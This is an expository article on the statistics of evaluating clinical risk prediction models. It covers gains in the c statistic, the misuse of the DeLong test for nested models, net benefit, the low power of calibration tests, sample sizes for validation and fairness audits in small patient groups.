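The change in the c statistic also depends on how good the model was already. If the model's score and the marker both follow bell curves, and are unrelated to each other among patients with the event and among those without it, then

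new c = Φ(√(z² + d²/2))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, z is the value for which Φ(z) equals the old c statistic, and d is the average difference in the marker between patients with and without the event, in standard deviations. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, simulated a marker with a d of 0.6, which means that each standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Adding it to 15 other markers raised the best achievable c statistic from 0.841 to 0.861. The same marker would do much more for a worse model:

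| c statistic without the marker | With the marker | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

The marker has the same odds ratio in every row, so a gain of 0.01 can come from a weak marker or from a strong one added to an excellent model.

### A test that misses real improvements

Researchers often test a marker twice on the same data. They first test whether its coefficient is significant in a model with the established predictors, and then whether adding the marker significantly increases the c statistic. For the second test they commonly use the DeLong test, which divides the difference between the two c statistics by its estimated standard error.

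The test of a marker's coefficient and the test of the change in the c statistic often disagree. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, describe a study of body mass index as a predictor of high-grade prostate cancer. The coefficient for body mass index had a P value of 0.001, but the rise in the c statistic, from 0.718 to 0.725, had a P value of 0.6. A reader could conclude that body mass index is associated with the cancer but doesn't help to predict it.

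That can't be right, at least for the true risks in the whole population. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, proved that a marker's coefficient is zero if and only if adding the marker leaves the c statistic unchanged. They begin with the fact that correct risks based on more information rank patients at least as well at every threshold. If the c statistics are nevertheless equal, the risks calculated with and without the marker must have the same distribution, and therefore the same variance. But the variances obey a simple rule:

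variance with the marker − variance without it = average of (risk with the marker − risk without it)²

If the left side is zero, the marker doesn't change anybody's risk. The two tests therefore test the same hypothesis, and when their results conflict, at least one result is wrong.

Researchers usually test for a change in the c statistic with the DeLong test, which was designed to compare two separate diagnostic tests. Here the models are *nested*, meaning that one contains all the predictors of the other plus the marker. Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011), in *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, give two reasons why the test fails for nested models. It treats each patient's score as independent of the others, although all the scores depend on the same estimated coefficients. It also assumes that a useless marker will lower the c statistic as often as raise it. But if a useless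 marker happens to be lower in patients who had the event, the regression gives it a negative coefficient, and the model still seems to improve. In their simulations of a useless marker, the c statistic fell only about 20% of the time.

Under the DeLong test's assumptions, its statistic should have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 when the marker is useless. In one set of simulations, the mean was 0.35 and the variance was 0.23. With so little variation, the statistic almost never passes 1.96, the threshold for significance. The problem remained when the number of patients was doubled from 250 to 500.

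The table compares the DeLong test with an ordinary test of the coefficient in three simulations. The real markers have moderate odds ratios of about 1.35 to 1.45 per standard deviation.

| Simulation | Useless marker significant: coefficient test | Useless marker significant: DeLong test | Real marker significant: coefficient test | Real marker significant: DeLong test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seshan and colleagues, 250 patients | 6% | 0% | 67% | 13% |
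| Vickers and colleagues, 500 patients | 4.3% | 0.2% | 90.5% | 35.9% |
| Pepe and colleagues, 1,000 patients | 5.1% | 0.2% | 90.8% | 28.0% |

(Half of the patients in the Vickers simulation had the event, according to the text and appendix, although the heading of the results table gives 20%. Pepe's 1,000 patients included 100 with the event.)

In the Vickers simulation, a non-significant coefficient is stronger evidence against the assumed effect than a non-significant DeLong test. The non-significant coefficient has a likelihood ratio of 0.10, which would lower a 50% probability that the marker has the assumed effect to 9%. The non-significant DeLong test has a ratio of 0.64, which would lower it only to 39%.

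Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012), in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*, also found that the test is too conservative for small and moderate effects, because its statistic does not follow a bell curve when the marker is useless. They advise testing only the marker's association with the outcome and, if that is significant, estimating the change in the c statistic with a confidence interval. Vickers and colleagues recommend a similar sequence, followed by an analysis of how the marker would affect decisions. Pepe and colleagues consider the size of the gain more important than whether there is one. They think researchers who do want to test the gain should test it against a minimum worthwhile improvement instead of zero, which is similar to using an equivalence margin.

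Researchers who follow this advice literally will estimate the gain only when the coefficient is significant. They should publish the gain and its interval whether or not the coefficient is significant, as with any other estimate.

### Is the c statistic to blame?

Vickers and colleagues wrote that comparing c statistics has "vastly inferior statistical properties". Chen and colleagues, at the US Food and Drug Administration, objected that Vickers and colleagues had misused the DeLong test in their simulations. The test is meant for comparing two finished models on new patients, but Vickers and colleagues built and tested their models on the same patients. When Chen and colleagues simulated two fixed models of equal quality, the DeLong test gave a false positive about 5% of the time, as it should.

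They also found that coefficient tests can be unreliable in small samples. With 16 markers and 30 events, a useless marker was significant 10.3% of the time with the likelihood ratio test and 7.8% with the Wald test. Both rates were close to 5% in larger samples.

Seshan and colleagues, however, report that comparing c statistics is invalid even in validation samples. The two groups are probably answering different questions. A useless marker almost always gets a coefficient slightly different from zero, which makes the finished formula slightly worse. The DeLong test on new patients can show whether one finished formula predicts better than another, which a hospital needs to know when choosing between them. It is less suited to showing whether the marker is informative, because an informative marker could still make a formula worse if a small study estimated its coefficient badly.

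Researchers still use the DeLong test on nested models. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate* (2026) compared how well a blood-clotting score predicted death with and without lactate in patients with cirrhosis and bleeding in the upper gut. The difference had a P value of 0.073, which is poor evidence that lactate adds nothing. In one example from Pepe and colleagues, a marker had a DeLong P value of 0.12, but its coefficient had a P value of 0.009.

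*Association between the perivascular fat attenuation index* (2026) used the test on models built from the same 160 patients too, but it also reported the size of the difference. The c statistic was 0.915 for a combined model and 0.902 for C-reactive protein alone (P = 0.020). The paper describes this advantage as small in absolute terms.

### Lipoprotein(a)

Lipoprotein(a) is a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. In 1993, the Physicians' Health Study, which followed male doctors in the United States, reported no association between lipoprotein(a) and later heart attacks. According to *Lipoprotein(a) as a Causal Risk Factor for Cardiovascular Disease*, a 2025 review, the Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration had enough data to show an association in 2009, when it combined 36 cohorts with 126,634 participants. The adjusted risk ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.13 (95% interval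 1.09 to 1.18) for each standard deviation of lipoprotein(a). Waldeyer, Makarova and colleagues (2017), in *Lipoprotein(a) and the risk of cardiovascular disease in the European population*, cite the Collaboration's result as a 27% higher risk in the top third than in the bottom third.

A single cohort can easily miss an association as weak as a risk ratio of 1.13 per standard deviation. Detecting it with 80% power requires about 525 events. With 100 events, power is about 23%, and a null finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.81.

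Studies still report null findings like this. *Lipoprotein(a) as a predictor of mortality in hospitalised patients* (2025) followed 520 people with heart disease for two years. The association between high lipoprotein(a) and major cardiac events was "not statistically significant", with a hazard ratio of 1.29 and an interval from 0.98 to 1.7. These patients were much sicker than the Collaboration's and were grouped differently, so the two results are not directly comparable. But the estimate of 29% higher risk is close to the Collaboration's 27% and gives little reason to doubt it.

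Although the association is real, lipoprotein(a) adds little to a model that already includes the usual predictors. The Collaboration reported in 2012 that the gain in discrimination was very small. The formula for the c statistic also gives a very small gain, from 0.75 to about 0.752 for a marker with a risk ratio of 1.13 per standard deviation. *Clinical Utility of Lipoprotein(a) and LPA Genetic Risk Score in Risk Prediction* (Trinder, Uddin and colleagues, 2020) reports an association with cardiovascular disease in 283,540 British adults, but only modest gains over two standard risk scores. For heart failure, *Lipoprotein(a), family history of cardiovascular disease, and incidence of heart failure* (2023) reports that lipoprotein(a) added 0.00031 to a c statistic of 0.776, which means the model would rank about three more of every 10,000 pairs of patients correctly.

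*Combined prognostic value of lipoprotein(a) and an integrated inflammatory-lipid index* (2026) reports a much larger gain in people with diabetes and acute heart disease. Adding lipoprotein(a) raised the c statistic from 0.695 to 0.738. The patients and the outcome were different, but so was the starting model, which included only smoking, alcohol, two kinds of cholesterol and earlier procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, and left out age, sex and blood pressure. A marker can seem valuable partly because it stands in for predictors that researchers left out.

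A small average gain can also hide a large difference for a few people. *Lipoprotein(a) and Cardiovascular Disease*, a 2026 review, reports that people in the highest category of lipoprotein(a) have two to three times the coronary risk of those in the lowest. Suppose that 5% of patients have a level that multiplies their odds by 2.5, and that 10% of all patients have the event. Those with the high level then have a risk of 21%, and the others 9%. Yet the c statistic for having a high level is only 0.53, because knowing who has a high level does not help rank the other 95% of patients against one another.

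### C-reactive protein

C-reactive protein, which rises in the blood during inflammation, has a stronger association with heart disease. *The Role of Emerging Risk Factors in Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2017) cites a large pooled analysis in which each standard deviation increase in the protein's level, on a logarithmic scale, was associated with a 37% higher risk of coronary disease (interval 27% to 48%). Genetic studies then found no higher risk of heart disease in people whose genes give them higher levels of the protein, with a risk ratio of 1.00 (interval 0.90 to 1.13).

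The genetic result is good evidence of absence, since the interval excludes an effect anywhere near 37%. But it concerns whether C-reactive protein *causes* heart disease, so it is not evidence against using the protein as a predictor.

The Collaboration also measured how much C-reactive protein improves prediction, and reported a small gain in 2012. The estimate was precise because the Collaboration had pooled data from so many people.

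The largest recent study had more favourable results. Kurt, Reugels and colleagues (2025), in *C-reactive protein and cardiovascular risk in the general population*, measured the protein in 448,653 British adults with no known disease of the arteries. After adjustment for many other factors, those with levels above 3 milligrams per litre had a 34% higher rate (interval 29% to 39%) of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death than those below 1 milligram per litre. Their absolute risk over the study was 2.63%, compared with 1.97% in the group with the lower levels.

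Kurt and colleagues argue that earlier studies underrated the protein because they relied on the c statistic. They instead report how much the protein improved the fit of SCORE2, a European risk score. The fit statistic rose from 5,358 to 5,931, which is highly statistically significant, but with almost 400,000 people in the analysis, even a tiny gain would be significant. If the scores follow a bell curve, this improvement corresponds to a rise in the c statistic of a little under 0.01.

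They also report a "net reclassification improvement" of 14.1%, using a version of the measure that has no risk categories. It counts any change in predicted risk, however small, as an improvement if it goes up for someone who later had an event or down for someone who did not. The 14.1% is the sum of 2.4% for people who had an event and 11.7% for people who didn't, not the share of people who moved to a more accurate risk category. The 2.4% means that, among people who had an event, the new prediction was higher for about 51.2% and lower for 48.8%.

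This measure can also mislead in other ways. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *The net reclassification index (NRI)*, show that it can be positive even for an uninformative marker if the model fits badly. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* adds that it may mislead when a marker does not follow a bell curve. C-reactive protein, for example, is strongly skewed.

Measuring C-reactive protein could change treatment for people whose risk is near the treatment threshold. Suppose a doctor offers preventive drugs to people with a ten-year risk above 10%. Someone whose risk is 8% with a low level of the protein would have a risk of about 10.6% with a high level, so the measurement could determine whether they get the drugs. But three-quarters of the participants had a SCORE2 risk of 6.3% or less. Raising the rate by 34% would take a risk of 6.3% to about 8.4%, so for most of these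 people the doctor would make the same decision with or without the measurement. Kurt and colleagues recommend that future guidelines consider routine measurement, but they acknowledge that its clinical utility "remains to be established".

### Net benefit

*Net benefit* measures whether a model leads to better decisions. It counts the patients whom the model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts those it selects needlessly, after giving each needless treatment a smaller weight:

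net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients, and t is the risk above which doctors treat. This threshold determines how much weight a false positive gets. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 20% is willing to treat four people needlessly to treat one who needs it, so each false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive.

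The table shows the net benefit per 100 patients for the imaginary risk factor. The model predicts 10% for everyone without the factor, and either 16% or 9% when the factor is included.

| Treat patients with a risk above | Without the factor | With the factor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 12% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With either model, doctors treat everyone at a threshold of 5% and nobody at 20%. The factor makes a difference only at thresholds between about 9% and 16%.

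The gain at 12% is equivalent to finding 0.9 more patients who need treatment per 100, without treating anyone needlessly. Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, prefer the improvement in net benefit to any other single-number summary of what a marker adds.

Estimates of net benefit often have wide confidence intervals. Pepe and colleagues give an example with 284 patients suspected of having a narrowed kidney artery. Doctors can confirm the diagnosis only with a risky invasive procedure, so they want to reserve it for patients who probably have the condition. The researchers added creatinine, a blood measurement of kidney function, to a model based on age, body mass index and an abnormal sound from the abdomen.

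| | Without creatinine | With creatinine | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c statistic | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |
| Net benefit per 100 patients, threshold 25% | 6.4 | 8.6 | 2.2 (−0.6 to 5.1) |

Creatinine's coefficient had a P value below 0.001, but the interval for the change in net benefit includes both a slight loss and a gain of 5.1 per 100. A gain that size would be large, because only 24 in every 100 patients had the condition.

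Pepe and colleagues say the significant coefficient is enough to conclude that creatinine improves the model's performance. That is true of overall performance, but the imaginary factor shows that a real predictor can have a gain of exactly zero at a particular threshold. Whether creatinine leads to better decisions at the 25% threshold remains uncertain.

A hospital still has to use one model or the other. If it already measures creatinine in these patients, adding creatinine to the model costs almost nothing, so the model with the higher estimated net benefit is the better choice even though the interval for the difference includes zero. Waiting for significance would mean using the model that is probably worse. The interval is more useful for deciding whether to collect more data first, and doing so is worthwhile if a wrong choice would do serious harm.

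The gain from an expensive marker has to justify its cost. At a gain of 2.2 per 100, doctors would have to measure creatinine in about 45 patients for the equivalent of one extra correct diagnosis. At the upper end of the interval they would need about 20, and at the lower end measuring it would do more harm than good. Few hospitals would object to 45 routine blood tests, but 45 brain scans would be much harder to justify on the same evidence.

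## If a validation study finds no problem, is the model sound?

A validation study that finds no problem is good evidence for a model only if the study was large enough to reveal problems that matter. Even then, the evidence applies mainly to patients like those in the study. A small sample makes a real effect or error less likely to reach statistical significance. This works against researchers testing a risk factor, who usually hope for a significant result, but it helps researchers checking a finished model for errors, who hope for a non-significant one.

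### How researchers check a finished model

In an *external validation*, researchers apply the finished formula to patients whose data were not used to build it and compare the predictions with what happened. These patients may come from the same hospital at a later date or from somewhere else. The researchers check both discrimination, with the c statistic, and calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

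| Level | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the overall event rate | Observed events divided by expected events |
| Weak | The predictions are also neither too extreme nor too cautious | Calibration slope, ideally 1 |
| Moderate | Of the patients given a 10% risk, 10% have the event, and so on for every risk | A curve of observed against predicted risk |
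| Strong | The risk is right for every combination of predictor values | Unattainable in practice |

A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues cite a comparison of two British models of heart disease and stroke in two million patients. The models' c statistics were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model, but the Framingham model overestimated risk. If doctors treated every man with a predicted ten-year risk above 20%, those using QRISK2 would treat 110 of every 1,000 men and those using the Framingham model would treat 206.

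### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

The most popular calibration test sorts patients by predicted risk, divides them into ten equal groups, and compares the observed number of events in each group (O) with the expected number (E), which is the sum of the group's predicted risks. For groups of n patients, the test statistic is the sum over all ten groups of

(O − E)² / (E × (1 − E/n))

Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk for a group of 100 patients, and 15 of them have the event instead of 10. That group adds 25/9, or about 2.8, to the total. The total must reach roughly 16 to 18 to be significant (the exact figure depends on whether the model was built on the same patients), so the test will usually miss this error. In a study ten times as large, the same error means 150 events instead of 100 and adds about 28, which is enough for the model to fail the test even if its other predictions are perfect.

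Researchers often treat a non-significant result as proof of good calibration. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate* states that a P value above 0.05 "indicates acceptance of the null hypothesis" that calibration is good. By that rule, 13 of the 17 models it lists for predicting death count as well calibrated. *The role of systemic immune-inflammation Index in predicting the diagnosis*, a study of severe pneumonia in children, reports that P values of 0.19 and 0.16 indicate good calibration.

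Hosmer, Hosmer and colleagues (1997), including two statisticians who devised the test, measured how often it misses a faulty model. In *A comparison of goodness-of-fit tests for the logistic regression model*, they generated data from known formulas, fitted models that left out part of the formula, and counted how often the test was significant.

| What the model missed | 100 patients | 500 patients |
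|---|---|---|
| A slight curve in the effect of a measurement | 29% | 80% |
| A strong curve | 95% | 100% |
| A yes/no factor that changes the effect of the measurement moderately | 4% | 4% |
| A yes/no factor that changes it drastically | 5% | 7% |

In the last row, patients with the highest value of the measurement have a 20% risk without the yes/no factor and a 90% risk with it. The model omits the factor and predicts a risk of roughly 55% for all of them. With 500 patients, the test detected this error in 7% of samples, barely more than the 5% expected for a perfect model. The test misses the error mainly because it groups patients by predicted risk, not because the sample is small. About 55% of the patients grouped together at this predicted risk have the event, so the average looks right although the prediction is wrong for every one of them.

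The result can also depend on the software. Hosmer and colleagues fitted one model to data on 189 births and ran the test in six statistical packages. All six gave the same coefficients, but they divided the patients into groups slightly differently, and the P values ranged from 0.020 to 0.159.

In very large samples the test has the opposite fault. *Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care* (2007) simulated intensive-care patients whose observed mortality differed from predicted mortality by only 0.4%. The test was significant in 10% of samples of 5,000, 34% of samples of 10,000, and all samples of 50,000. So a pass with 5,000 patients is almost no evidence against this flaw (likelihood ratio 0.95), while a failure with 50,000 may reveal only an error too small to matter. *External validation of prognostic models for critically ill patients* (2007) found the same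 sensitivity to sample size when it tested four models on 41,239 Dutch intensive-care admissions and on smaller samples drawn from them. It advises against using significance tests in validation at all.

Researchers sometimes blame a failed calibration test on sample size. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model*, which predicts kidney injury in patients with sepsis, reports a calibration P value of 0.11 in the patients used to build the model and 0.002 in the validation patients. It still considers the model adequately calibrated, on the grounds that even minor errors can be significant in cohorts of moderate size. But a minor error is usually significant only in a very large cohort. In a moderate one, a P value of 0.002 suggests a substantial error or an unlucky sample. The paper's calibration curve, which it describes as acceptable, is more relevant evidence than either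 P value.

### Curves and reversed tests

Van Calster and colleagues recommend against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test because it has low power and its P value doesn't show the kind or size of the error. They prefer a calibration curve, along with the slope and a comparison of average predicted and observed risk. The curve shows a doctor whether the model is wrong near the risk at which treatment starts, where an error changes decisions, or only among patients whom everyone would treat anyway. *Risk Prediction Models for New Vertebral Fracture After Vertebral Augmentation*, a review of models for elderly patients, also warns that passing the Hosmer–Lemeshow test is not enough evidence on its own.

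Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020), in *Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples*, modified the goodness-of-fit test to check whether the misfit exceeds an acceptable amount, so a model no longer fails for a trivial error just because the sample is huge. Liu and Fernández (2020), in *Discussion on "Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models"*, extended the modified test to outcomes with several ordered categories, such as a pain scale, and simulated models with small flaws. With a million observations, the ordinary test was significant in 52% to 72% of samples, depending on the scenario, and the modified test in none.

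That may be the right answer for small flaws, but under the modified test a model still counts as acceptable until the data show otherwise, so a poor model can still pass because the sample is small. The limit Liu and Fernández used also has no clinical meaning. It is the amount of misfit that would, on average, put an ordinary test of a million observations at the threshold of significance.

A test that reverses the burden of proof, like the equivalence tests for risk factors, would solve the small-sample problem. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, calculate a confidence band around the whole calibration curve, assuming only that the true risk never falls as the predicted risk rises. If doctors would tolerate an error of three percentage points, the model passes if the entire band lies within three points of perfect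 agreement. In a small study, the band will be too wide for any model to pass. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) describes a similar test for a broader class of outcomes, including amounts and counts.

### Ten events or a hundred

The simplest check of calibration is to divide the observed number of events by the expected number. A ratio of 1 means perfect agreement on average, and a ratio of 2 means that twice as many patients had the event as the model predicted. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give a formula that leads to the standard error of its logarithm:

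standard error = √((1 − event rate) / number of events)

Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10% for 100 patients, and exactly ten of them have the event. The ratio of observed to expected events is a perfect 1, but the standard error of its logarithm is √(0.9/10) = 0.30, so the 95% interval for the ratio is e^(−0.588) to e^(0.588), or about 0.56 to 1.8. The true average risk of such patients could be anywhere from about 5.6% to 18%. With 1,000 patients and 100 events, the standard error is 0.095 and the interval is 0.83 to 1.2.

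The same perfect agreement is much stronger evidence in the larger study. Observing ten events where the model predicted ten favours an accurate model over one that underpredicts risk, with a true ratio of 1.5, by about 2.5 to 1. Observing a hundred where it predicted a hundred favours the accurate model by more than 9,000 to 1. A study would need about 310 events, or 3,100 patients, to narrow the interval to between 0.9 and 1.11.

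Small validations of discrimination are just as unreliable. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, criticises a leukaemia study that built a model on 44 patients and tested it on ten others. The model put the three who relapsed in its high-risk group and the other seven in its low-risk group. In 100,000 simulated validations of this size, a mediocre model with a true c statistic of 0.7 ranked every pair correctly 6% of the time and did worse than chance 15% of the time. A model with a true c statistic of 0.8 usually scored between 0.75 and 0.85 with 100 events, and between 0.78 and 0.82 with 500.

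Some researchers call a model "validated" if the confidence interval for the c statistic in new patients includes the value reported when the model was built. Small studies meet this criterion more easily because their wider intervals are more likely to include the original value. MMRpredict's validation, with 35 mutation carriers, could easily have met it whether the model was good or nearly useless.

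### How many patients a validation needs

For years, the usual advice on sample size was a rule of thumb. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn from a large data set, and recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) replaces this with a calculation for each model. Researchers decide how narrow the confidence intervals should be for four performance measures: the observed/expected ratio, the calibration slope, the c statistic and the net benefit. They also enter the expected event rate, the expected c statistic and the likely spread of predicted risks, usually from the study that built the model. The calculation gives a sample size for each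 measure, and the study needs the largest.

Their example is a model that predicts whether adults hospitalised with Covid-19 will deteriorate, as 43% of patients did. The model had performed well in an earlier validation in 8,239 patients, but that was before vaccines, so it needed checking again.

| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients needed | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
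| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| c statistic | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Net benefit (as a share of its maximum), treating above 30% | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

The study therefore needs 949 patients, with about four times as many events as the rule of 100 requires. Riley and colleagues show why by simulating validations of a perfectly calibrated model. With 100 patients and about 43 events, the observed risk for patients with a predicted risk below 5% ranged from about 0 to 30%. With 100 events, the calibration curves still differed by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of the range. With 408 events, they differed by 5 to 15 points.

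When events are less common, studies need many more patients. Whittle and colleagues describe a model for recurrent blood clots, which about 10% of patients had within three years. Estimating its calibration slope with an interval 0.4 wide takes 3,600 patients, and narrowing the interval to 0.2 takes 14,250. They also extend the method to measures popular for machine-learning models, such as the share of positive predictions that are correct. In their Covid-19 example, none of these measures needed more patients than the calibration slope.

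Riley's method does not guarantee a precise answer, because researchers choose the precision targets. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* predicts which children with Kawasaki disease will develop large bulges in the heart's arteries. The method's software gave a minimum of 330 children and 33 events. The researchers had 443 children and 43 events, and the c statistic was 0.689, with an interval from 0.611 to 0.767. Narrowing that interval to a width of 0.1, as in the Covid-19 example, would require roughly 105 events. The validation was still large enough to reveal a serious fault, because the model clearly overestimated the children's risk until the researchers recalibrated it.

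Researchers also must guess the model's true performance before they start, and a wrong guess makes the intervals wider or narrower than planned. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) lets them enter a range of plausible values instead. They can then choose a sample size that gives, say, a 90% chance of reaching the precision they want.

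### Is the model fair to small groups?

A large validation study can still include very few patients from a minority group. Suppose a study of 1,000 patients includes 40 from a minority group, and 10% of each group has the event. Then 96 majority patients and four minority patients have the event. If the model detects 77 of the 96 (80%) but only two of the four (50%), the difference has a P value of about 0.19, and the researchers may report that performance did not differ between the groups.

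If the model detected only half of the minority patients with the event, this study would have about a 31% chance of finding a significant difference. If the probability of such a gap was 50% before the study, a null finding would lower it to about 41%. The overall results would not help much either. If the model predicted a 10% risk for minority patients whose true risk was 20%, and was exactly right for everyone else, the observed/expected ratio for all 1,000 patients would be about 1.04, which a study of this size could not distinguish from 1.

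Some groups are so small that no result could be significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes. Suppose, for example, that a model selects 10% of all patients for extra care but nobody from a group of 28. If it treated the group like everyone else, the chance of selecting nobody would be 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, so even excluding the whole group would not be significant at the 5% level.

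Comparing discrimination also requires large groups. *Development and internal-external validation of a risk prediction model for acute pain*, a study of patients treated for liver cancer, assessed fairness by testing whether the c statistic differed between men and women. Based on Steyerberg's simulations, a study with 100 events in each sex would have only about a 26% chance of detecting a fall in the c statistic from 0.80 to 0.75.

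Recent work on fairness checks treats low power as a central problem. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built artificial data with known disparities for 16 medical prediction tasks and tested how well an audit found them. They point out that an audit may find no disparity because none exists, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that its output looks the same in each case. For missed diagnoses, the sample size that matters is the number of people in the smaller group who had the disease, which can be far below the size of the group. The number of diseases in which a disparity was significant had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, and of 0.78 with the gap divided by the smallest gap the audit could detect. Whether a disparity was significant therefore depended partly on how many patients the audit had.

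Checking many groups makes detection harder still. If researchers test 20 groups at the 5% level, they can expect one false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by 20, but this lowers a comparison's power from, say, 80% to about 41%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which examines where clinical models disagree about the same patients, recommends that audits report their power and any such correction. In its data, the broad group of patients with heart diagnoses gave the clearest signal, and estimates for smaller groups within it were less certain.

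*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on fairness in machine learning, recommends treating a group as unresolved when it is too small to test, and publishing the raw gap, its confidence interval, the group's size and the smallest gap the study could have detected. Researchers who suspect harm can also look at evidence that doesn't depend on the group's size, such as which features the model uses and how a patient's background could affect those features. For instance, a model that predicts need from past spending on care is suspect for any group with poor access to care, even if the study includes only 30 people from that group.

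This is better than waiting for significance, because hospitals that correct only significant disparities will rarely correct those affecting the smallest groups, however badly the model serves them. The best remedy is to recruit more patients from these groups. To get 100 events in a minority that makes up 4% of patients, researchers would need an ordinary sample of 25,000 patients, but only 1,000 if they recruited directly from that minority.

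The problem begins before validation, because there is also less data on small groups when the model is developed. Unlike the audits, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* examines how precise a new model's predictions will be. In its breast cancer example of 920 women, 26% of them premenopausal, the predicted risks would typically be off by 3.2 percentage points for premenopausal women and 2.7 for the others.

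### One hospital or thirty

A large study that finds good calibration in every group still describes one place at one time. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that such a result can't show how the model will perform elsewhere, because patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time.

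They illustrate differences between places with a model that predicts death in hospital from Covid-19. Researchers tested the model on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries.

| Measure | Pooled estimate | Range expected in a new setting (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| c statistic | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Observed/expected deaths | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

The last column gives *prediction intervals*, which cover the likely result in one new setting, whereas a confidence interval for the pooled estimate would cover only the average. In the next hospital, deaths could be anywhere from less than a quarter to nearly twice the number predicted. A hospital with a ratio near 1 might have reported, correctly for its own patients, that the model predicted the right number of deaths.

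Differences in measurement can make a model look good for the wrong reason. One deep-learning model predicted hip fractures from X-rays with a c statistic of 0.78 in a randomly chosen test set. The c statistic fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture patients with similar patients without fractures, and to 0.52 when they also matched the scanner and details of how the hospital had ordered the X-ray. The model had apparently learned which scanners and procedures went with fractures. A random test set can't reveal this, because it contains the same scanners as the training data.

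EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, became less well calibrated over time. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, but 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, but 2.8% died. The c statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so researchers who checked only discrimination would have found no problem.

How many settings would be enough? Suppose researchers pick hospitals at random, run a validation in each that is large enough to reveal a serious failure, and find none. If the model fails in a share f of all hospitals, the chance of this clean record in k hospitals is (1 − f)^k. The largest f that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time is:

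| Hospitals tested, all with good results | Share of hospitals where the model could still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

A model that does well at one hospital could therefore still fail at many others. Good results at thirty hospitals rule out widespread failure, provided that the thirty include the kinds of hospital that will use the model. If all thirty are university hospitals, the calculation does not apply to small regional ones.

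Van Calster and colleagues say that good results from tens of varied locations, based on recent data and differing little between locations, would be "an important and reassuring finding", but would not guarantee good performance in a new location. Their title is stronger than this argument, since they also accept that a calibration curve close to perfect agreement, with a narrow confidence interval, can show that the predictions were appropriate in the setting studied. They recommend that a hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, then keep monitoring and updating it.

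A useful model can appear to overestimate risk during monitoring. If doctors act on its warnings and prevent some of the events, fewer patients will have the event than the model predicted. We can't tell this apart from a real calibration error using the observed outcomes alone, because we don't know what would have happened to those patients without the warnings.

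## If a trial finds no benefit from using a model, is the model useless?

A model isn't necessarily useless if a trial finds no benefit from using it. The trial tests the model together with the doctors who see its predictions and the treatments they give, so it can find no benefit from a good model because doctors ignore the predictions or because the treatment doesn't work. The trial may also be too small to detect the benefit. But unlike monitoring, a trial provides a comparison group of patients whose doctors didn't have the predictions.

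### From a prediction to a benefit

A model helps a patient only if it gives an accurate risk, a doctor sees that risk and changes the treatment because of it, and the new treatment works better than the old one. Some of the potential benefit is lost at each step. Suppose 10% of patients have the event, and the model correctly picks out a fifth of all patients whose risk is 30%.

| Step | Patients per 1,000 |
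|---|---|
| The model flags them as high-risk | 200 |
| Doctors change the treatment of 40% of those flagged | 80 |
| Patients among these who would have had the event | 24 |
| The new treatment prevents a quarter of those events | 6 |

The event rate falls from 10% to 9.4%. A trial would need about 76,000 patients to have 80% power to detect this difference. A trial of 2,000 patients would have about 7% power, and a null finding would have a likelihood ratio of 0.98, so it would barely change the probability that the benefit exists. If doctors changed the treatment of everyone the model flagged, they would prevent 15 events per 1,000 patients, and about 12,000 patients would give a trial 80% power.
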